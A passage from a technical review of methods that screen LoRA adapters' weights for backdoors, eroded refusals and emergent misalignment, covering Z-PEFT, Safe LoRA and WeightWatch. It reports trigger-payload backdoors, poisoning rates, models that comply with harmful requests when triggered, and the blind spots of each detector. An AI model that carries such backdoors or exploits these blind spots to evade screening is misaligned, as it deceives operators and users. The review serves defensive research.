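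Weight-only screening can work on 7B models, despite the failure on Qwen 2.5 7B. Pitzalis and colleagues separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly on Qwen 1.5 7B, and scored 0.9986 on Llama 2 7B. They used thousands of numbers per adapter and many labelled examples, while Lelle tested one statistic at a time. He suggests, but hasn't tested, measuring each adapter against clean adapters trained with several seeds, and combining the sizes of several kinds of matrix.

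Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT on five base models, with AUROCs of 0.991 or higher, but each time the training data included adapters for the same base model, so the results don't show that a trained detector carries over from one base model to another. Each input to Z-PEFT belongs to a particular layer and attention head, so a detector trained for one base model can't process adapters for a model with a different number of layers or heads.

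### A cut-off fits only one recipe

A cut-off can become useless when the rank changes, even on the same base model. Lelle trained twelve more Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapters, six at rank 8 and six at rank 32, half of them clean, and applied the rank-16 cut-off of 10.52 to them.

| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Result with the rank-16 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | Flags no adapter, clean or poisoned |
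| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | Flags all 30 poisoned and no clean adapters |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | Flags every adapter, clean or poisoned |

Within each rank, the statistic still separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. But changing the rank moved the clean scores by more than 20 percent, while poisoning moved scores by only a few percent. Lelle computed the scores from BA without the scaling factor α/r, but including it wouldn't remove the dependence on rank. He kept α at 16, so the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32, and the clean scores at the three ranks would become about 16, 10 and 6.

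Operators therefore have to set the cut-off using clean adapters with the same base model, rank and training recipe as the adapters they screen. They can easily keep the base model and rank fixed. When they upgrade the base model, they have to retrain users' adapters anyway, and could recalibrate the cut-off at the same time.

The training recipe is harder to hold constant because users' histories differ in length. Lelle trained every adapter on the same task for at most 200 steps, and he says he didn't vary training duration. Experiments by Putterman and colleagues suggest that the amount of training alone changes the singular values, so an operator might need a separate cut-off for each group of users with similar amounts of data. Z-PEFT relies less on size than Lelle's statistic does, since shape statistics such as concentration and entropy influenced its decisions more than norms did.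 That might make it less sensitive to the amount of training, but the study didn't test this.

### Why the prompt-based detector transferred

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter. It adds each phrase from a list to the start of known prompt injections and measures how often the adapter then classifies them as harmless. The score is the highest success rate of any phrase minus the average over all phrases. A clean adapter should respond about equally to every phrase, and a backdoored one much more strongly to phrases close to its trigger.

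The detector's cut-off of 0.025 was set on the small Qwen model and used unchanged on the other two models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the clean adapter scored 0.016 and the six poisoned ones at least 0.38. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three poisoned ones at least 0.168. The detector classified all 11 adapters correctly, though only two were clean.

The transfer makes sense because the score has the same meaning on every model. It is the difference between two success rates, which should be close to zero for an adapter without a backdoor, whatever its size or rank. The size of a weight change has no such baseline, since a value of 10 is normal for clean adapters at one rank and suspicious at another.

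The prompt-based detector does, however, depend on its list of phrases. In a further experiment on the small Qwen model with a different trigger, Lelle removed every phrase resembling that trigger from the list. The three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. The cut-off that had transferred well would have flagged the clean adapter and missed two of the three poisoned ones.

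It also suits adapters that do one task with a correct answer. A personal assistant that writes emails has no label that a trigger phrase could flip, so an operator would need another way to recognise misbehaviour. The operator of a personal service usually knows the training recipe but not the trigger, which favours a weight-only screen if the screen works on the service's base model.

### Measured running times and memory

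Pitzalis and colleagues timed the three detectors in the experiment that left out one news attack, using machines with 56 logical CPU cores and about 120 gigabytes of memory.

| Detector | Preparing the data and training | Scoring the test adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral detector (earlier version) | 1.45 minutes | 0.67 minutes |
| Z-PEFT | 30.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | 24 hours (the time limit) | 1.22 hours |

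Almost all of Z-PEFT's running time went to computing the statistics, which took 26.8 minutes for the 850 training adapters, or about 1.9 seconds each. Scoring the whole test set then took 1.1 seconds. The adapters had rank 256, so they were much larger than most personal adapters would be. Smaller files should take less time.

The memory requirements differ even more. Z-PEFT's statistics for all 850 training adapters fit in a 164-megabyte file, while the same adapters take up more than 3 terabytes in the form that PEFTGuard reads. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore had to reload PEFTGuard's adapters from disk throughout training, which took up part of the 24 hours. An operator could store Z-PEFT's statistics for every adapter it has screened and retrain the classifier in minutes when a new attack appears, whereas with PEFTGuard it would have to process the adapters again.

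### Related work and attackers who know the screen

No other group appears to have replicated either study. Two other papers from 2026 take different approaches to backdoored adapters. *LoRAScan* runs the adapter on incoming prompts and looks for spikes in the activations produced by the A matrices. On a DeepSeek model, it cut the success rates of three backdoors from 86–100 percent to 0–5 percent. An operator could use it to block suspicious prompts during service, but not to confirm that an adapter is safe before deploying it.

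The 2026 papers on weight-only detectors did not test them against attackers who know how the screen works, and theory rules out a general guarantee that a screen will catch every such attacker.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) repairs backdoored adapters. A backdoor distorts the directions in an adapter relative to its base model, and the method corrects those directions layer by layer without changing the base model's weights. Building a patch took under 20 seconds for every adapter tested, and the method suppressed five kinds of backdoor on three models while preserving ordinary performance. These results suggest that the directions of a weight change, which singular values leave out, contain useful information about backdoors.

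## Weight signs of lost refusals and broad misalignment

Unlike backdoors, safety erosion can occur without an attacker. So can emergent misalignment, a broad shift in behaviour that can follow narrow training. Many studies have measured both through models' behaviour, but few have looked for them in the weights.

### How much harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples does. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models. After one pass through Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, models fine-tuned with rank-128 adapters scored 0.30 (Llama 3.1 8B), 0.20 (Qwen 2.5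 14B) and 0.22 (Qwen 2.5 32B) for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, substantially higher than before. When the researchers pruned the models before fine-tuning, the scores were 32 to 88 percent lower. Such a defence would suit a personal service, because one change to the shared base model could protect every user's adapter.

How much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals depends heavily on the model and the dataset. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models answered harmful requests without using a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". For Llama 2 7B Chat, this rate was 3 percent before fine-tuning, 10 percent after training on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries, and 87 percent after training on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 harmless instructions and answers. On Llama 3 8B, Alpaca raised the rate by only about 3 percentage points at a suitable learning rate.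 A higher learning rate weakened safety more, but also made the model much less useful. On Google's Gemma, the dialogue summaries did not raise the rate.

The 87 percent figure overstates the danger because an answer without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. GPT-4 rated the same model's answers 2.25 on average on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, up from 1.06 before training. Still, these results suggest that an operator's choice of base model and training recipe could determine whether erosion affects almost none of its adapters or most of them.

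*DataShield* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activations, but the model had a stronger tendency to comply. An operator that controls training can include examples of refusals, as *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) suggests for adapters that specialise a model in one subject, but there have to be enough of them. When Hsu and colleagues tested this defence with about ten safety examples, the rate on Alpaca fell only from 87 to 80 percent.

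### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA is a method for repairing an adapter after training, and it doesn't need any training data. It compares the adapter with the change that alignment training made to the model. Developers often publish a language model both in its raw pretrained form and as a chat model that has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, Safe LoRA works as follows:

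1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights to get a reference matrix, V = W_chat − W_pretrained.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying ΔW by C emphasises the output directions that alignment training changed most and removes any that it did not change.
3. Measure the similarity between ΔW and CΔW as a cosine, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
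4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

For example, suppose alignment training changed a matrix along only one output direction. An adapter then changes the output along that direction with strength 1 for one input, and along a perpendicular direction with strength 3 for a perpendicular input. Multiplying by C leaves only the first change, so the similarity is 1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32. This is below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so Safe LoRA would correct this matrix.

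Like spectral statistics, the similarity score ignores the sign of the change. Flipping the sign of ΔW also flips the sign of CΔW, so their cosine stays the same. An adapter that undoes part of alignment training can therefore score as high as one that reinforces it. A cosine between ΔW and V would preserve the sign.

Hsu and colleagues first derived an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, then replaced it with C, which was about 250 times faster to compute and gave slightly better results. C is also preferable algebraically, because the matrices they adapted in Llama 2 7B are square. If V has full rank, the exact formula therefore gives the identity matrix, which leaves every adapter unchanged. The exact version still reduced harmfulness in their test, perhaps because V lacked full rank or because of rounding errors.

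The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests without a refusal phrase. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 3 percent for Llama 2, 6 to 7 percent for Llama 3 and 2 percent for Gemma.

| Model | Training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
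| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dialogue summaries only | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma | Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 93.3% | 32.4% |

For the first row, Hsu and colleagues corrected every adapted matrix. The corrected model matched the original almost exactly on safety and general ability, so deleting the adapter would have worked about as well. The second row is better evidence that the method can be selective, because they corrected only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices and the model kept nearly all its gain in summarising dialogue.

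The number of matrices that needed correction varied with the model and the share of harmful training data. Llama 3 needed corrections to about 35 percent of the matrices, compared with 11 percent for Llama 2. When Hsu and colleagues raised the share of harmful training data from 10 to 30 and then 50 percent, the number of matrices they corrected rose from 7 to 18 and then 34. An operator would not know the share of harmful data in a user's history, so it would have to choose the threshold some other way.

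### Does the similarity score predict harm?

Repairing an adapter doesn't show that the score can identify which adapters need repair. Hsu and colleagues published one similarity score for each of three Llama 2 adapters, calculated from the distance between ΔW and CΔW instead of the cosine.

| Training data | Similarity to the corrected adapter | GPT-4's harmfulness rating (1–5) | Harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase |
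|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.80 | 2.25 | 86.7% |
| Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 0.73 | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.45 | 4.66 | 95.8% |

The score ranks the three adapters in the same order as GPT-4's ratings. But the Alpaca adapter got the safest-looking score, even though it had stopped using refusal phrases in most of its answers. Personal adapters are more like the Alpaca adapter than like one trained only on harmful examples, so a threshold that flags only the adapter in the last row would miss the loss of refusals that an operator should expect.

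Later work found further problems with the score. In *Colluding LoRA* (2026), a harmless adapter scored highest and a harmful one lowest, but the gap was too small to separate them reliably. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 and found that an off-the-shelf chat model was not a good enough reference for Qwen 2. *CSULoRA* (2026), which introduces a newer repair method based on the same idea, acknowledges that the difference between an aligned model and its pretrained version is a noisy proxy for safety and may include unrelated changes.

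Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the underlying assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions of the alignment difference and, separately, of the weight change from training only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each weight change lay within those directions. The share was about the same for both kinds of training, and random directions gave similar results. A screen based on this share therefore could not tell a maths adapter from a harmful one.

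The alignment directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. Keeping only the part of an update along them preserved more maths ability after maths training, and more harmfulness after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and aren't specific to safety. They also trained models on a mixture that was 20 percent harmful and removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, with no selective gain in safety.

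These results weaken the case for using Safe LoRA's score as a detector, but don't test the score directly. Ponkshe and colleagues kept or removed directions across all matrices, while Safe LoRA corrects only the matrices with the lowest scores. Their measures of overlap also ignore sign, so they can't show whether harmful training reverses the alignment change.

The cosine between two weight changes keeps the sign. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) includes a small test on Llama 3.1 8B. One training run used data that weakens safety even though its answers are harmless, and a matched run used the same answers with ordinary instructions. The first run's weight change was closer to those from two kinds of openly harmful training, with cosines of 0.13 and 0.23, against 0.04 and 0.20 for the matched run. These margins are small, and they come from only the 5 percent of entries where the two runs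 differed most. An operator couldn't choose entries this way because it has no matched run for a user's adapter.

### Where safety training acts

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that the weight change from safety training responds more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones, mainly through a few input directions. It moves the activations of unsafe inputs into output directions that the original weights hardly use, and leaves the activations of safe inputs mostly unchanged. The pattern was clearer for stronger safety training methods and higher learning rates.

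They also applied task arithmetic to safety by moving the weights further along this difference than training had. This made a model with a weaker form of safety training more resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards, and it still performed well on safe inputs.

This finding suggests a more specific screen than Safe LoRA's. An operator could record the few input directions that safety training's weight change acts on, then check whether an adapter changes the model's response to them in the opposite way. But Jain and colleagues studied safety training, and their results don't show that harmless personal adapters weaken refusals by reversing its effects. An adapter might instead add a general tendency to comply that outweighs the safety change without altering it, which would fit *DataShield*'s results.

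Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the activations of harmful and harmless prompts mostly occupied the same directions. This can be consistent with Jain and colleagues' results and with *DataShield*, because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions but be centred on different points. Overlapping directions therefore don't rule out a screen based on where the activations of unsafe inputs lie.

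### A direct test against harmful behaviour

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports the closest test of whether weights predict harmful compliance. Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Ten were harmless, trained on the preferred answers in a public dataset of human comparisons between pairs of answers. Another 14 were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Eight of these learned to prefer the more harmful answer in each pair, and six learned to prefer the less helpful one. Most of the rest were made by writing directions taken from the model's activations straight into the adapter matrices.

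Paul computed the size and shape of each ΔW, and the cosine between its leading output directions and those of an average harmless adapter. A classifier using these numbers separated harmless adapters from altered ones with an AUROC of 1.00. The cosines influenced its decisions about ten times as much as the shape statistics and thirty times as much as the size statistics.

He then gave the adapted models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. On average, models with harmless adapters complied with 11 percent of the instructions, those with adapters trained on harmful preferences with 27 percent, and those with adapters trained to be unhelpful with 15 percent. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

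This correlation may have little to do with safety. All ten harmless adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning, and all 14 altered ones came from DPO. The classifier scored the harmless adapters near 0.001 and the altered ones near 0.999, so it may have learned to recognise the training method. The unhelpful adapters scored about as high as the harmful ones, although they complied with only slightly more requests than the harmless ones. Training harmless adapters with DPO would have separated the two explanations, but Paul did not do this.

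The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.00 on the adapters written directly into the matrices, because it ranked all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. The directly written adapters had made the model produce gibberish, so this failure is weak evidence about refusals. But it is another case of a detector ranking unfamiliar adapters in reverse, as weight classifiers trained on other adapter types did with AdaLoRA.

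Among the adapters trained on harmful preferences, the Frobenius norm of ΔW had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. More training steps made both the weight change and harmful compliance larger, so an operator that already knew an adapter was learning harmful preferences could use the norm to estimate how compliant the model had become. In a user's adapter, a large norm might only mean that it was trained on a long history of emails.

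Paul notes that he built every altered adapter on purpose, and that changes arising from ordinary data are untested and probably harder to detect. No published study appears to have predicted refusal loss from the weights of adapters trained on ordinary users' data. An operator could test this by training adapters with its normal recipe on data from a few hundred consenting users, asking each adapted model the same harmful questions, and checking whether any weight statistic predicts refusal loss in adapters left out of the fitting. Because every adapter would come from the same recipe, a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the training method.

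### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original emergent misalignment experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

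Emergent misalignment can arise in an adapter with very little capacity. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it on Qwen 2.5 14B with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice, following a 2025 experiment by Turner and colleagues. The shape statistics cannot distinguish such an adapter from a harmless rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 weight difference has one non-zero singular value, so its concentration and stable rank are always 1 and its entropy is always 0, whatever the adapter has learned.

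Rao and colleagues also saved the adapter every five training steps and looked for sudden changes in the direction of its vectors, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw such a change around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases, when they switched the model to safe advice and back. They conclude that these changes don't consistently match the model's behaviour. They also found that a few dozen safe examples seemed to correct the model, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the safe and risky answers similar in length.

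Emergent misalignment is a different problem from lost refusals. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their responses to harmful questions hardly changed, so there was no strong sign of the problem on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model answers harmful requests. An operator that calibrated a weight screen only against refusal tests could therefore miss emergent misalignment, and would need a second set of labelled adapters to look for it.

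### A direction shared by some misaligned models

Separately trained misaligned models can resemble one another internally. Researchers measure this by computing a misalignment direction for each model, which is its average activations during misaligned answers minus its average during aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Nadaf got 0.90 for a related measure on three models, compared with 0.11 by chance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds on this finding to trace which parts of the model contribute to the direction.

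In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity between misalignment directions depends on the format of the training data. They extracted the directions from versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B trained on different datasets and compared them across all layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
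| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets were advice or conversation, but not when one was code. Removing a direction taken from another model can also increase misalignment. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues removed that model's own misalignment direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1.3 percent, but when they removed the insecure-code model's direction instead, it rose to 15.3 percent.

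Personal adapters learn mostly from emails and conversations, so the shared direction may apply to many of them, but a programmer's adapter might need a different one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in different ways, so a single direction may not cover them all.

### Could the shared direction become a weight template?

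The shared direction is a direction in activations, while a weight-only screen sees only ΔW. For a rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes into the model's main stream of activations, the connection is easy to write down. If ΔW = σuvᵀ, d is the misalignment direction and x is the layer's input, the adapter pushes the activations along d by

σ(d·u)(v·x)

An operator can use the adapter file to compute σ and d·u, which measures how closely the adapter's output direction matches d. But the sign of the push also depends on v·x, and x comes from running the model. The same adapter could push towards misalignment on some inputs and away from it on others. An operator could run the base model once on ordinary text to get typical values of x, then reuse them for every adapter.

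This calculation also covers only direct effects. A personal adapter often changes the query and value matrices, whose outputs pass through further steps before they reach the residual stream. Changes in early layers also affect what later layers compute.

Nadaf's test comes closer to a weight template. For a set of questions, he measured how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B preferred a misaligned answer over an aligned one. He then calculated the gradient of this preference, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower it. An operator could compute this gradient once and use it as a template to compare with every user's ΔW.

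The finished weight changes of three misaligned models matched the gradient five to seven times less closely than the first training step on insecure code did, and also less closely than the first training step on harmless chat. A screen based on this gradient might therefore rate a harmless adapter as more suspicious than adapters known to cause misalignment. However, Nadaf compared finished adapters with single training steps, and a finished harmless adapter might match the gradient less closely than a first step on harmless chat does.

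His other experiments suggest that activations are a better place to look than weights. When he removed a set of related directions from the activations throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, though the model failed to learn its narrow task. Removing the same directions from the weight updates during training changed almost nothing. Three attempts to edit the misalignment out of finished weights also failed, and in one case the model rebuilt nearly all of the removed pattern. All these results come from one model.

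None of these experiments used a template to score new adapters as misaligned or harmless. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Arturi and colleagues on weight subspaces that misaligned models share. That paper would be the natural starting point for such a test. The test should include adapters trained on harmless conversations in the same format, because any two adapters trained on advice may share directions unrelated to misalignment.

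## Reading what an adapter learned from its singular vectors

When a screen flags an adapter, the operator still has to find out what the adapter learned. Singular vectors can help because they correspond to particular inputs and outputs, while singular values measure only how strong each part of the change is. If a backdoor makes the model write "HACKED" whenever it sees "cf", the operator would hope to find an input direction v that responds to "cf" and an output direction u that leads to "HACKED".

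Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, and software may return either pair, so u alone doesn't show whether the adapter pushes activations towards u or away from it. Singular values don't show this either, because they are never negative. An operator can recover the sign by reading u and v together.

### Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary

A language model picks its next token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more likely the token. The same comparison works for a singular vector:

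1. Take u from a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to. The attention output matrix is one example.
2. Compute the dot product of u with each token's vector.
3. List the tokens with the highest and the lowest scores, since the sign of u is arbitrary.

Reading an adapter's singular vectors takes only the adapter file and the base model's vocabulary vectors. The result is approximate, because later layers can change the effect of a direction. An operator can read a value matrix by first passing its directions through the frozen output matrix. The method doesn't suit a query matrix, which only changes which words attend to one another, so its directions don't correspond to output words.

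Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on their Llama 3.2 3B adapters, alongside the classifier they trained on spectral statistics. They projected the strongest direction of the output matrix at layer 21 and looked for the first token from "HACKED" among the 20 highest-scoring tokens. When none appeared, they recorded a rank of 21.

| Adapters | Average rank of the first payload token |
|---|---|
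| Harmless | 21.0 |
| 1% of training examples poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 |
| 5% poisoned | 4.75 |

At 5 percent poisoning, the planted word was usually near the top of the list. At 1 percent it was almost never readable, although the classifier made no mistakes on a test set that included adapters poisoned at that rate. A classifier can therefore detect a change in the weights even when its content can't be read from the singular vectors.

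The researchers also knew which word to look for. An operator would not, and would have to spot it among 20 tokens per direction, for several matrices in every flagged adapter. The tokens could still help with false alarms caused by harmless habits. If the top tokens form a user's usual email sign-off, the operator can probably dismiss the alarm, though this reveals a little of the user's mail to the operator. Safety erosion would be harder to identify this way, since a model that refuses less often has no single planted word.

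### Monitoring many directions with WeightWatch

Reading only the strongest direction misses whatever an adapter stores in a weaker one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, keep the 20 strongest directions per matrix and use running text to learn when the model uses them. Their method, WeightWatch, has four steps:

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices that write into the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block.
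2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure the cosine similarity between the activations after that layer and each of its directions, and record the lowest and highest values. User and assistant tokens get separate ranges.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

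Finding the directions requires only the weights, and for a LoRA adapter it takes little compute. The QR shortcut for singular values also gives the vectors, because multiplying Q by a singular vector of the small matrix M gives the corresponding u. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 directions per matrix, so a limit of 20 would discard none. But most of PADBench's adapters change only the query and value matrices, and WeightWatch examines neither, so an operator would have to extend the method to cover such adapters.

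Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate the advantage of weight-derived directions with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no triggered prompts to include. One of the weight-derived directions separated the two groups cleanly, but it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a reader who checked only the strongest would have missed it.

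### The bound on false alarms

WeightWatch has a false-alarm guarantee that doesn't depend on any labelled adapters. Suppose the operator has calibrated one direction on n − 1 harmless conversations, and a new harmless conversation arrives from the same source. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the new one does with probability 1/n. The same is true of the highest value. The chance of a false alarm on this direction is therefore at most 2/n, and with t directions it is at most

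2t/n

Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations, 45,000 of them for calibration, and skipped the last three layers. In a 32-layer model that leaves 29 layers and 1,160 directions, so the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent, or about 10 percent if user and assistant ranges count separately. The measured rates were below 1 percent. One likely reason is that an unusual conversation often falls outside several ranges at once, but the bound adds up the false-alarm rates for each direction as if the alarms never coincided. The 0.01 tolerance also helps.

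The guarantee is weaker for a personal adapter. For a user with 500 past conversations, the bound would be above 1, which guarantees nothing. The operator could calibrate on a large public collection instead, but the bound would no longer apply because the user's own conversations would come from a different source. Each adapter also has its own directions, so each needs its own ranges.

### Backdoors and removed topics

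Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows how many triggered inputs WeightWatch flagged from the prompt alone, and how many it had flagged by the end of the answer.

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger designs | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
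| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, two triggers needed together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

They summarize these results as WeightWatch flagging 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions, which holds for eight of the nine set-ups. In the ninth, it flags 67 percent, and that model is a LoRA, the kind that matters most here. They attribute the lower rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the ordinary conversations used for calibration. When they retrained the model with three invented trigger words, WeightWatch flagged 53 percent of the prompts and 70 percent of the completions, so common words explain only part of the problem.

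The quality of the fine-tuning data also mattered. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on a small and inconsistent dataset, often wrote incoherent text. WeightWatch flagged 56 to 99 percent of triggered completions in these models, depending on the trigger design. Regenerating the data and retraining the models raised this to between 93 and 100 percent. Detection may also be less reliable on personal adapters, because users' histories are often small and inconsistent.

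BEAT, which only sends prompts to the model, flagged at most 32 percent of triggered prompts on the models with poisoned feedback, at a 2 percent false positive rate. WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7 percent of them with fewer false positives.

WeightWatch flags inputs rather than adapters, so an operator could use it to block a triggered request during service. It can't find the backdoor in advance if no calibration text contains the trigger. The published version widens its range after each alarm, so it may let the same trigger through the second time. An operator would do better to widen a range only after checking the flagged input.

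A fixed trigger is easy to detect, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that developers had fine-tuned to suppress a whole topic. WeightWatch flagged 91 percent of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95 percent of completions about harmful subjects in a model trained to break down when asked about them. It flagged only 36 percent in a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positives on ordinary conversations stayed below 1.8 percent. The method can therefore detect a broad change that has no trigger, but not reliably.

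### What the directions showed in released models

Calibration text can also help explain a direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and asked GPT-5.1 to summarise in at most ten words what they had in common. They then searched the summaries for keywords.

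About 5 percent of the directions in Llama and Qwen had summaries that mentioned refusals, versus 1.6 percent in OLMo. OLMo's developers publish its fine-tuning data, so the researchers could compare the model's directions with that data. They classified 3,000 examples from each of OLMo's two fine-tuning stages.

| Topic | OLMo directions | Qwen directions | Llama directions | OLMo training examples |
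|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.8–7.7% |
| Poetry | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.07–0.13% |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.10–0.13% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.7–3.7% |

The Midjourney directions are striking because nobody had documented that OLMo was trained on such prompts, and the training data did contain them. But the evidence is thin, with three or four examples in each sample. The directions also match the data poorly for mathematics and for politics, which is fairly common in the data but absent from the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour, and they recommend checking behaviour before trusting a direction's label. Despite all its mathematics examples, OLMo solved only 8.5 percent of problems in a school mathematics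 test, while a Llama model solved 80.6 percent.

The paper's behavioural checks gave mixed support. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in half of its answers, which fits its many emoji directions. OLMo used them in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent, although those two models had almost the same share of emoji directions.

An operator could label an adapter's directions in the same way and look for ones related to refusal. A label would show that a direction is connected with refusing, but not whether the adapter makes refusals more or less likely. That also depends on v·x, as with the misalignment direction, and the operator could compute v·x on the same conversations. No published study has tested this on personal adapters.

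### Image adapters that nobody may test by generating

Some people train adapters for image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Sites that host adapters can't solve this problem with behavioural testing, because generating an image to check an adapter may itself be illegal. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) proposes reading the weights instead. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, never trained or tested an illegal adapter. They used the apparent age of people in harmless synthetic portraits as a stand-in, so their results show that an adapter's subject is readable from its weights but don't measure how well the method detects illegal material.

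An adapter's description is a poor substitute for inspecting its weights, because the uploader writes it and can leave out anything. Of the 63,288 image adapters whose records the team collected from one large site, only 21 percent came with a detailed account of their training.

The detector uses the strongest output direction, u₁, and works as follows:

1. Train harmless adapters with known subjects, varying the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random so that a classifier can't rely on the training recipe.
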